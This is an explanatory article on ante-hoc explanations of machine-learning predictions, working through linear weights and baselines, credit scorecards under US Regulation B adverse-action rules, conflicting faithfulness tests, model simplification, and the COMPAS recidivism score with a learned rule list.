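# Ante-hoc explanations: what a model's own weights can and cannot tell its users

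## What an ante-hoc explanation is

An ante-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's prediction, made up of numbers that the model itself used to compute it. For example, a lender that scores applicants by adding up points can show an applicant the points, and a clinic that estimates heart risk with a formula can show how much each measurement added. The term comes from the Latin for "before this", and the usual contrast is with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, typically because nobody can follow the model directly. Interest in both grew as lenders, hospitals and courts took up statistical models, some of them far too large to follow by hand. Ante-hoc explanations have the clear advantage of using the model's own numbers, but it is harder to settle whether those numbers are useful to the person who reads them.

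### From weights to contributions

The simplest readable model is a weighted sum. It takes some facts about a case, its features, multiplies each by a fixed number, the feature's weight (statisticians say coefficient), and adds the results to a starting value:

score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ is its weight and b is the starting value. The score may itself be the prediction, or the lender may turn it into one by approving everyone above a cut-off. A computer works out b and the weights from past cases, then uses the same values for every person it scores.

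Suppose an imaginary lender uses two features, income in thousands and number of missed payments, with weights of 0.5 and −6 and a starting value of 20. An applicant who earns 40 and has missed two payments gets

20 + (0.5 × 40) + (−6 × 2) = 28.

A contribution is what one feature adds to one particular prediction, and it always depends on a baseline, the reference case used for comparison. Compared with somebody who earns nothing, this applicant's income contributes 0.5 × 40 = +20. If the baseline is instead an average applicant who earns 50, has missed one payment and scores 39, income contributes 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5 and the missed payments contribute −6, which together explain the 11-point gap between the two scores. Changing the baseline flips the sign of income's contribution even though its weight stays the same, so two lenders could use the same model and correctly report different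 contributions for income, one +20 and the other −5.

A feature attribution is a list that scores each feature's part in a prediction. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) adopts a definition of explanation that fits the lender's case well. Under this definition, a model's parameters are evidence with no meaning of their own, and they become an explanation once somebody states how the model uses them.

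### A disputed label

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) gives the standard definitions. Post-hoc explanations come from a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of an opaque model's behaviour, while ante-hoc models produce their explanations in the same way as they compute their decisions. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, replaces the opaque model with a simple one that imitates it around a single case. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output, and an explanation based on an imitation may not be faithful.

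Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, found that researchers use "post-hoc" fairly consistently but "ante-hoc" in several senses. Some mean a transparent model that explains itself. Others mean only that the same model produces both the prediction and the explanation, or that some part of the model serves as the explanation. Sokol and Vogt take a stricter definition from Cynthia Rudin, a critic of post-hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions. It covers models whose form obeys constraints from the field where they are used, so that their designers can judge whether to trust them. All these definitions assume that someone can read the model, but researchers either don't specify who or assume an expert. A patient may not understand a model that an engineer reads easily.

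A decision tree sorts cases by a sequence of questions until each case reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. Anybody can read a tree of five questions, but no reader can take in a tree of five thousand, even though it is just as transparent because every question can be inspected. Software can help by printing only the questions that one case passed through, or by comparing two neighbouring leaves and reporting which answer would have sent the case to the other leaf. Researchers call the second kind of report a counterfactual explanation, because it names a change in the input that would have changed the prediction. Both reports are post-hoc in the sense that the software produces them after training, but they are also exactly true of the tree.

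Sokol and Vogt sort explanations by where their information comes from. Endogenous information comes directly from a transparent model and uses that model's own features, so it is truthful no matter when someone extracts it. Exogenous information comes from a second, explanatory model or from a different representation of the data. The source of the information seems a sounder basis than timing for calling an explanation ante-hoc. By that standard, an ante-hoc explanation draws on the internal quantities (weights, points, curves, concept scores) of an inherently interpretable model, which is a model whose designers restricted its form so that suitably trained people can follow it. The explanation is still ante-hoc if someone tidies it up a little afterwards.

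Some post-hoc explanations are also faithful. If someone changes one input of an opaque model and runs it again, the new output is a fact about the model, though only about that one case. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar accepts counterfactuals as faithful for this reason. He is warier of LIME and of Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among its features. But he also notes that in a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its value, minus that feature's average effect. The −5 and −6 above therefore come directly from the lender's model and are also Shapley values.

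Sokol and Vogt condense their view into a formula that Sokol had published with Peter Flach in 2021:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Context)

In the formula, transparency stands for what the model reveals, the bar reads as "given", and context covers both the setting and what the reader already knows. Reasoning is the interpreting that a person or an algorithm still has to do. The formula is useful mainly for locating failures. A linear model with few weights may take embeddings as input, which are long lists of numbers that encode an image or a text without a name for any single entry. Its weights are visible, but no amount of reasoning will make much sense of them. With decision trees, the reasoning can go wrong. Sokol and Vogt cite a 2022 study by Andrew Bell and colleagues in which people shown a picture of a tree tended to pick the feature in its top question as the most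 important one, although a feature further down can matter more.

### How much of the model a reader has to grasp

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two standards that people often mix up when they call linear models readable and neural networks opaque. The stricter one is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The weaker one, decomposability, requires only that each input, parameter and step make sense on its own, as when a question in a tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton also considers whether anyone can prove that the learning procedure will settle on a unique answer. A regression with hundreds of named features can be decomposable even though it has too many terms for a person to simulate. Lipton concludes that no class of model is inherently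 readable, and that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by these standards, and caps the depth of its standard decision trees so that a person can work through them.

Users can understand a model's parts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. This is presumably because frail people get vaccinated more often, so vaccination stands in for frailty when the model has no other feature for it. Each weight correctly describes how its own model uses vaccination, but neither measures the effect of the vaccine.

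Lipton left "reasonable time" to the reader's judgement. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, try to replace this with a test. They represent the model as a graph of inputs, operations and connections and cut the graph into pieces. They attach to each piece a claim about what it does and evidence for that claim, which may be a derivation or an experiment. Then they do the same for the way the pieces combine, level by level, until one claim covers the whole model. A model is inherently explainable if such a set of claims exists and covers every piece and every combination. A model that fails the test might still be explainable in some other way. By this standard, a list of contributions alone is only evidence for an explanation, because it contains no claim about what the model does.

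A regression with five features easily qualifies as an ante-hoc explanation because each feature contributes its weight per unit, and the five contributions add up. With 10,000 features, each contribution is just as easy to understand, but knowing that all 10,000 add up tells a reader almost nothing. If the features fall into sensible groups, such as demographics and lab values, an author can explain the groups first and then how they combine. If software generated the features and they don't form such groups, the regression probably doesn't qualify.

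A small neural network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer fails for a different reason. Its structure doesn't suggest how to divide it into meaningful pieces. Merry and colleagues give the example of a network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output. Its 336 connections have about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets to search for such pieces. In a sparse network, where most connections are missing, the gaps suggest where one piece ends and another begins. This guidance matters more than the number of subsets, since even a sparse network with 100 connections has about 10³⁰. Merry and colleagues argue for this advantage of sparse networks but do not demonstrate it, since the model they explain in full is a regression.

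That model, PREDICT, estimates five-year risk of heart and circulatory disease in about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices. It has twelve predictors and three interaction terms, derived from the records of 401,752 patients. Its baseline is sensible, because age, blood pressure and cholesterol ratio are measured from the average for the patient's sex. A woman's age therefore contributes nothing at 56.1 years, and each further year multiplies her predicted rate of events by about 1.08. If she has average blood pressure, being on blood-pressure medication multiplies the predicted rate by 1.40. This weight reflects the fact that doctors prescribe the medication to people who are already at high risk. Changing the entry from "yes" to "no" lowers the predicted risk, but nobody should expect that stopping the medication would lower the patient's actual risk.

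Merry and colleagues spell this out in their explanation. They acknowledge that a model can pass their test for being explainable and still be wrong about the world, or still be unexplained because nobody has done the work. They also wrote the PREDICT explanation for academics who know predictive models, and they count the paper's readers among those who verify it. This gives little evidence of how well a family doctor or a patient would understand the explanation.

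The definition is still changing. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) starts from the user and sets three premises about concepts, which are properties with human names, such as "round", that the model represents as variables. First, each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user. Second, the concepts alone must determine the output. Third, the model may combine them only in ways the user can work through, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

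### Who reads the numbers, and three questions

*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) proposed asking to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is, because a person's role shapes what they want from the system. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists five audiences, including policymakers and auditors. For a single prediction, it is most useful to distinguish three people.

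The person affected by a decision, such as a loan applicant, wants to know what would change it. Recourse is the ability to get a better decision by changing something within one's power, and in much of the older literature an "actionable" explanation simply means one that shows how to do this. The professional who uses the output, such as a loan officer or a doctor, has to decide whether to rely on it in the case at hand, and needs reasons in terms of features they know. The developer can correct the model, for example by cleaning the training data or removing an unwanted behaviour. An explanation is actionable for one of these people if it lets that person do something useful, and it may well be useless to the other two. Orgad and colleagues add the demanding condition that the person would not have made the same decision without the explanation.

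In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about mock-ups of AI systems and developed terms for the different roles. If a system recommends 30 mg of penicillin, that is the output. The doctor is the user, and prescribing 50 mg instead is the decision. The patient, who may never see the screen, is a stakeholder, and the patient's reduced pain is the outcome. The interviews yielded 60 actions, from opening a patient's record to phoning a pharmacist, which relied on 12 kinds of information. When asked what they would do with a list of the model's variables, one doctor could name only trusting the application more, which Mansi and colleagues count as an action. It seems safer to count trust only when it changes what the doctor does. The mock-ups did not respond to clicks, so the catalogue records what people said they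 would do.

Anybody who receives an explanation read off a model can put three questions to it.

*Is the number used in the computation, and can it be used to predict what happens when it changes?* For the imaginary lender, this can be worked out by arithmetic. Raising the weight on income from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the applicant's score by 4. In larger models, someone has to test this by experiment. Orgad and colleagues call an explanation faithful if changing the part it names has the predicted effect and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

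Inspecting the model cannot show whether a reader understands the explanation correctly. The people who misjudged the top question of a decision tree were looking at an accurate picture of the tree, and researchers found the mistake only by studying people.

Some readers may be able to act on a number that others can't. The applicant learns that two missed payments lowered the score by 12 points, but cannot go back and pay on time. The loan officer may notice that both payments were missed in a week when the bank's own payment system was down, and overrule the score. The developer may decide that the model should stop counting payments from more than five years ago.

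## A credit scorecard: from weights to points to stated reasons

A credit scorecard is a table that gives an applicant points for each of a few facts, such as how long they have been borrowing. The lender adds up the points and approves everyone who reaches a cut-off. Scorecards show how a weight becomes an explanation, because a US lender that refuses an applicant has to give reasons and can read them off the card.

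### From log-odds to points

A scorecard usually starts as a logistic regression. This is a weighted sum like the imaginary lender's earlier, except that the sum predicts log-odds. If p is the probability that an applicant repays, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

An applicant with a 95% chance of repaying has odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94. The model uses log-odds because a weighted sum can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

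The lender then cuts each feature into ranges, or bins. One typical feature is utilisation, the share of their available credit that an applicant has already borrowed. The binned model has a separate weight for each range of utilisation and adds the weight for the applicant's range, rather than multiplying utilisation by a single weight. This lets the effect of utilisation rise steeply in one place and level off in another. The drawback is that, if one range runs from 60% to 89%, an applicant at 60% gets the same weight as one at 89% but may get quite a different weight from one at 59%.

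Nobody wants to add up weights like 1.39 by hand, so the lender converts log-odds into a friendlier scale:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

The lender sets the scale by choosing how many points should double the odds of repayment. Doubling the odds always adds ln 2, about 0.693, to the log-odds, so the factor is the chosen number of points divided by ln 2. A hypothetical lender that wants 20 points to double the odds gets a factor of 20 / ln 2 = 28.85. If it also wants a score of 100 to mean odds of 20 to 1, the offset is 100 − 28.85 × ln 20 = 13.56.

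The offset and the starting value b are the same for every applicant, and a lender can spread them over the features so that the points alone add up to the score. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that b is −0.47. Then 28.85 × −0.47 cancels the offset, and the points for each range are simply 28.85 times its weight, rounded:

| Utilisation | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 2.60 | 75 |
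| 10–29% | 2.08 | 60 |
| 30–59% | 1.39 | 40 |
| 60–89% | 0.69 | 20 |
| 90% or more | 0 | 0 |

An applicant who has borrowed 70% of her available credit gets 20 points for utilisation. She also gets 15 points for the length of her credit history and 30 for recent inquiries, which are other lenders' checks of her credit file. Her total is 65 and the cut-off is 100, so the lender refuses her. Being 35 points short divides her odds of repaying by 2^(35/20), or about 3.4. The model gives her odds of about 6 to 1, an 86% chance of repaying, compared with 95% at the cut-off.

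### Why the largest number is not the main reason

The size of a regression weight depends on the unit of its input, so ranking the weights by size doesn't reliably show which inputs matter most. Suppose that, before binning, the lender's model had a weight of 0.12 for each year of credit history and −0.10 for each recent inquiry. History looks slightly more important. If the lender records history in months instead, its weight becomes 0.01 and inquiries look ten times as important, yet every applicant's score stays the same.

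Statisticians often deal with this by multiplying each weight by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between people. With a standard deviation of 8 years for history and 2 for inquiries, the results are 0.96 and 0.20, whether the lender measures history in years or months. These figures help compare features across all applicants, but they don't explain why the lender refused this applicant.

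Binning also solves the problem of units, since every feature is now measured in points, but the zero on each feature's scale is still arbitrary. The lender could add 50 points to every range of utilisation and raise the cut-off from 100 to 150 without changing any decision. The applicant's 20 points for utilisation would become 70, going from one of her lower numbers to her highest. A points value therefore needs a baseline, just as the imaginary lender's contributions did.

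The obvious baselines are the maximum that anybody can get and the average over all applicants:

| | Points | Maximum | Lost against maximum | Average | Lost against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 20 | 75 | 55 | 40 | 20 |
| Length of history | 15 | 60 | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 65 | 185 | 120 | 125 | 60 |

The main reason for the refusal depends on the baseline, even though the model is the same. Comparing her points with the maximum makes utilisation the main reason, with 55 points lost. Comparing them with the average makes it her short history, with 30 points lost.

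The two columns differ because the loss against the maximum includes the gap between the average and the maximum, which is the same for every applicant. She lost 55 points on utilisation because she scored 20 below the average, which is itself 35 below the maximum. For history, the gap between the average and the maximum is only 15 points. A lender that uses the maximum will therefore tend to give utilisation as a reason even to people whose utilisation is ordinary.

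### What a US lender has to state

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in US lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, in which lawmakers argued that consumers would benefit from learning, for example, that a lender had refused them because they had not lived in the area long or had recently changed jobs.

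Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons and indicate the principal ones. Telling the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, according to the wording quoted in the forum thread *reg b adverse action*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rule, explains in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

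A lender also cannot pick the nearest phrase from a standard form. The instructions to the sample forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, give the example of a lender that checks only bank references. It must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". If a lender used a credit score from an outside agency, a separate law requires it to disclose up to four key factors behind that score (or five, if inquiries are one of them), but the CFPB does not accept those factors as a substitute for the lender's own reasons.

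But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the CFPB says it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This seems to fall short of what the lawmakers of 1976 had in mind, since their own examples included the direction. A refused applicant can probably guess that her credit history was too short, but with "age of automobile", another CFPB example, she might not know which way it counted. The lender must still disclose such a factor if it was an actual reason. Nobody has to tell her the points, the baseline or the distance to the cut-off, though the lender can read all three from its card.

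The CFPB's commentary names two methods for selecting the reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, which for this applicant puts history first. Or it may compare her with applicants whose total was at or slightly above the cut-off. Suppose these people average 38 points for utilisation, 27 for history and 37 for inquiries, a total of 102. The refused applicant is then 18 points behind on utilisation, 12 on history and 7 on inquiries, so utilisation comes first. The two approved methods can therefore give different main reasons, and the lender may choose either method.

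Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either named method. The CFPB doesn't name distance from the maximum. For this applicant, it gives the same order as the comparison with people near the cut-off, but it won't always do so because it inflates utilisation for everyone. With only three features, the lender could avoid the problem by listing all of them. On a scorecard with twenty features and room for four reasons, the choice of baseline determines which features are left out.

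### The rules in late 2026

These duties were still in force in November 2026, although the CFPB had withdrawn some of its guidance on them. A 2022 circular stated that lenders owe accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision, and a 2023 circular covered the proper use of the CFPB's sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave the same general grounds for all of them, mainly that it wanted to reduce compliance burdens and was cutting back enforcement, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". Such guidance is generally non-binding, so the withdrawal did not change the regulation or its official commentary, but lenders may well face less scrutiny.

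The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the amendment removed the "effects test", which had allowed claims over lending practices with unequal effects on protected groups, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB still lists notification of adverse action among the things the regulation covers. A separate rule in May 2026 dropped denial reasons from the data that small-business lenders report to the regulator, which will presumably make them harder to check in bulk.

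National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* reports that no court stayed the April amendments, which took effect on 21 July. Two days later the CFPB updated its fair-lending examination procedures, which still include a module on lenders' models, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures*. On 29 October, Rouzer (2026) announced a lawsuit against the amendments in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) lists the three changes the plaintiffs want the court to overturn, none of which concerns the statement of reasons.

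### A bank's procedure for models with interactions

The CFPB's two methods work well when the score is a sum of points. In many larger models, features interact, so the effect of one depends on the value of another. It is then unclear how much each feature contributed, even after the lender has chosen a baseline.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure for such models that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 and for which the bank later filed a patent application. The bank's researchers group related features into factors that a letter can name, so several measures of credit history become one factor. They then calculate how much higher the applicant's log-odds of default are than those of an approved reference profile. They divide this difference among the factors using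 Shapley values, which average each factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors could switch from the reference's values to the applicant's. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

On a card without interactions, as in any linear model, the shares follow directly from the weights, and calculating them is the same as filling in another column of the table above.

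The bank's researchers discuss several reference profiles, but their worked example uses one at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the cut-off instead, for three reasons. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving her, one of the CFPB's own methods uses applicants near the cut-off, and an applicant who wants to improve needs to know where she fell short of qualifying. Their argument seems right, because someone who is better than three-quarters of people on every feature is probably far above the cut-off, so the 75th-percentile profile has much the same drawback as the maximum.

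Choosing which reasons to state is harder when factors interact. In one of their examples, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and inquiries 2.5, each independently. The bank's procedure splits the 4 evenly, giving history and utilisation 2 each, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilisation would lower the log-odds by the full 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

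The lender could instead rank each factor by what happens when only that factor changes. But some models apply a penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting just one changes nothing, so this method would give neither factor any credit for the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement. They conclude that a lender using the bank's procedure should justify why shares of responsibility ought to decide what applicants hear about first, given that one purpose of the notice is to help them find errors and improve. (Whether the reasons really help is a question for a later section.)

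### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

Testing which explanation is more faithful may not settle such questions for regulators and developers. Researchers have developed many tests for this, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that three well-known ones can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

*Infidelity* measures how well a feature attribution predicts the change in the model's score when someone alters the input. It is the average squared error of those predictions, so lower is better. *Sufficiency* measures how far the score falls when only the features picked out by the explanation remain. A small fall is better, because it means those features nearly support the prediction by themselves. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the score falls when those features are removed, and a large fall is better.

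The proof uses a small invented model with four features, A to D, each of which is either on or off. With all four on, the score is 20. Turning off A alone lowers it by 12, and turning off B, C or D alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. With only two features on, the score is 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D. Three feature attributions then compete, and for sufficiency and comprehensiveness each one picks out its two highest-scoring features:

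| Attribution (A, B, C, D) | Features picked out | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does best on one test. The top one perfectly predicts the effect of turning off any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But A and B alone score only 1, so it has the worst sufficiency. For the same reason, removing C and D leaves a score of 1, so the attribution that picks out C and D does best on comprehensiveness.

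Shanklin and colleagues built this model to produce the conflict, so it proves that reversals are possible but doesn't show how common they are. In their view, the tests check different claims. An attribution may be meant to predict changes in the score, to name features the prediction depends on, or to name features that would be enough to support it. Requiring it to "be faithful" doesn't specify which.

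An additive scorecard largely avoids the problem. With the average as the baseline, the refused applicant lost 60 points. Giving her average values for history and utilisation restores 50 of them, and inquiries account for the other 10. For any pair of reasons, the points it covers and the points it leaves out always add up to 60, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency must rank pairs in the same order. The exact points lost also predict the effect of restoring any feature to the average, so their infidelity is zero. The explanation read from the card therefore scores best on all three tests. It would do equally well with the maximum as the baseline, so the lender can't use the tests to choose a baseline.

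### Shortening a model that is too long to read

A lender's model may have dozens of features instead of three. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, start from a fitted model that is transparent but unwieldy and measure what it loses as they shorten it. Their model multiplies the features together, each raised to its own power:

z = α · x₁^β₁ · x₂^β₂ · … · xₘ^βₘ

Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted sum, with the exponents β as the weights. The equation fitted to one set of loans has 42 features.

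The mildest simplification is pruning, which keeps only the features with the largest exponents. Lumadjeng and colleagues first rescale every feature to the same range, from 0.01 to 10.01, which avoids the usual problem of units when ranking exponents by size. A "directional rule" goes further and keeps only whether each remaining feature raises or lowers the risk. A scorecard version splits each feature at its median into a yes-or-no condition worth one to five points, and a tally counts how many conditions are met. In the scorecard, for example, exponents of 1.4 for utilisation, −0.9 for months employed and −0.4 for age become 5, 3 and 1 points. Points here count towards risk, so an older applicant with high utilisation and short employment scores 5 + 3 = 8, which exceeds a threshold of 6.

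Lumadjeng and colleagues tested each version on four public datasets. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of bad cases for a random one:

| Dataset | Cases | Share of bad cases | Full equation | Pruned | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 395,492 | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
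| Credit default | 30,000 | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| Account fraud | 151,112 | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Card fraud | 284,807 | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Pruning barely reduced performance, although the loan equation that Lumadjeng and colleagues print went from 42 features to seven. A different method, which forces most exponents to zero during training, kept the same features on three of the datasets and nearly the same ones on the fourth. Dropping the sizes of the exponents made little difference except on the loan data. The scorecards performed much worse, but this is probably weak evidence about the ones lenders use. Lumadjeng and colleagues split each feature in two at the median to isolate the effect of splitting, whereas the invented card above has five ranges for utilisation alone.

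The loan rule predicts default from facts such as the total interest received and the time since the last payment, which exist only once somebody has the loan. A lender could therefore use it to flag borrowers who may be in trouble, but not to decide on an application or explain a refusal.

Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed the shortened versions for two of the datasets to 36 people. Between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction, and people found all three simpler forms easier than the pruned equation. For practical use, the 14 respondents from finance and risk chose the directional rule in 57% of cases and a scorecard or tally in 29%. The 20 AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% and a scorecard or tally in 72%. The groups were small and nobody used the rules to make a real decision, but the difference suggests that developers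 shouldn't rely on their own preferences when choosing a format for loan officers.

A short rule can also predict well while disagreeing with the equation it came from. Lumadjeng and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs of cases that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the credit-default data, the directional rule performed as well as the full equation, but τ was only 0.74, so the two put about one pair in eight in opposite orders. On the loan data it was 0.57. A developer can often estimate this in advance from the correlation ρ between the two scores' logarithms, which follows from the exponents and the training data:

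τ = (2/π) · arcsin(ρ)

On three datasets the estimate was off by 0.017 on average. It failed on the account-fraud data, with an average error of 0.236, because many cases there had tied scores.

This disagreement matters for a lender that has to state its reasons. If the lender makes its decisions with the directional rule, the reasons it reads from the rule are exact. If it keeps deciding with the 42-feature equation but shows applicants the rule because it is easier to read, some applicants will receive reasons that don't match how they were scored.

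## COMPAS and a short rule list: explaining after the fact compared with reading the model

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company that sells it, equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the formula secret, so outsiders can't read the reasons for a score from the formula, as a lender can with its own scorecard. They have to work backwards from the scores, and those who did this with records from Florida disagree about what they found. Other researchers trained a list of three rules on the same records, and it predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

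### ProPublica's regression

In 2016 reporters at ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later court records. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants had scored 5 or more, compared with 23% of white defendants. Anyone can check these figures without knowing how COMPAS works, because they depend only on the scores and the court records.

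The reporters then tested whether race still made a difference between otherwise similar defendants. Using data on 6,172 people, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted a score of 5 or more from race, sex, age band, number of previous offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. The weight for being black was 0.477. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no previous offences and no later one, the regression gives a 17.9% chance of a score of 5 or more. For a black man with the same record it gives 25.9%, which matches ProPublica's figure of "45 percent more likely". If both men have five previous offences, the chances are 45.5% and 57.3%, an increase of only 26%. The weight on race is the same in both comparisons, but it produces a smaller percentage increase when the baseline chance is higher.

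In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant claimed that its scores are equally accurate for black and white defendants. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), a rejoinder in the journal *Federal Probation*, concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown bias. ProPublica's own figures give the company some support, since 63% of black and 59% of white defendants who scored 5 or more reoffended. The two sides were partly measuring different kinds of fairness, and their dispute does not settle whether the weight of 0.477 describes anything inside COMPAS.

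### An attempt to reconstruct the formula

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that it doesn't. They start from the company's documentation, which gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum:

risk = −w₁ · age − w₂ · age at first arrest + w₃ · history of violence + w₄ · vocation and education + w₅ · history of noncompliance

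The last three terms are subscales that combine questionnaire answers. The documentation doesn't give the weights. If it did, the formula would be about as readable as a scorecard. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) accepts that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if it weren't secret.

Rudin, Wang and Coker then plotted each person's raw score (before conversion to the 1–10 scale) against age. People with no criminal history before their current arrest should have the lowest score for their age. If the documentation is right, these lowest scores should fall along a straight line. Instead, the lowest scores for general reoffending fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. They subtracted this curve from everyone's score and trained several models to predict the remainder,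 with and without race. The best model had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They concluded that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS probably depends on race only weakly, if at all. In their view, race looked important in ProPublica's regression because the regression assumed a straight-line effect of age, and black defendants in the county tended to be younger.

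This criticism doesn't quite fit the regression ProPublica published, which used three age bands instead of assuming a linear effect of age, but it still partly applies. On the reconstructed curve, a 25-year-old scores about 0.82 higher than an otherwise identical 45-year-old, yet the regression puts both in the same band. If black defendants are younger within that band, the weight on race can include part of the effect of age. ProPublica's weight of 0.477 on race is therefore a reasonable summary of how the scores differed between groups, but poor evidence of how the formula treats race. Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

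The reconstruction has problems too. Rudin and colleagues had no data on the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use, which they expected to be highly correlated with race. They also acknowledge that only the company can verify their hypotheses. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, they respond to a suggestion that the documented formula was only an informal description. They ask whether the real formula applies an undisclosed function to age, which would explain the curve.

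Even the number of inputs is disputed. Rudin puts it at more than 130, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the questionnaire's 137 items don't enter the risk score. The table of subscales in Rudin, Wang and Coker's own paper lists only 26 items for each score, plus the two ages. This weakens one of Rudin's arguments against COMPAS, that long forms lead to mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain an error, but only about 25% of forms with 28 do.

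But mistakes happen, and secrecy makes them harder to correct. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who was refused parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score. He found the wrong entry on his form but couldn't show that it had affected his score. If he had known the weight on that entry, he could have worked out how much the error changed his score.

### Three rules learned from the same records

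Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wanted to know whether a fully readable model could predict as well as COMPAS. They developed an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) and trained it on 6,907 of ProPublica's records. A typical result reads:

1. If the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict reoffending.
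2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–22 and has two or three previous offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

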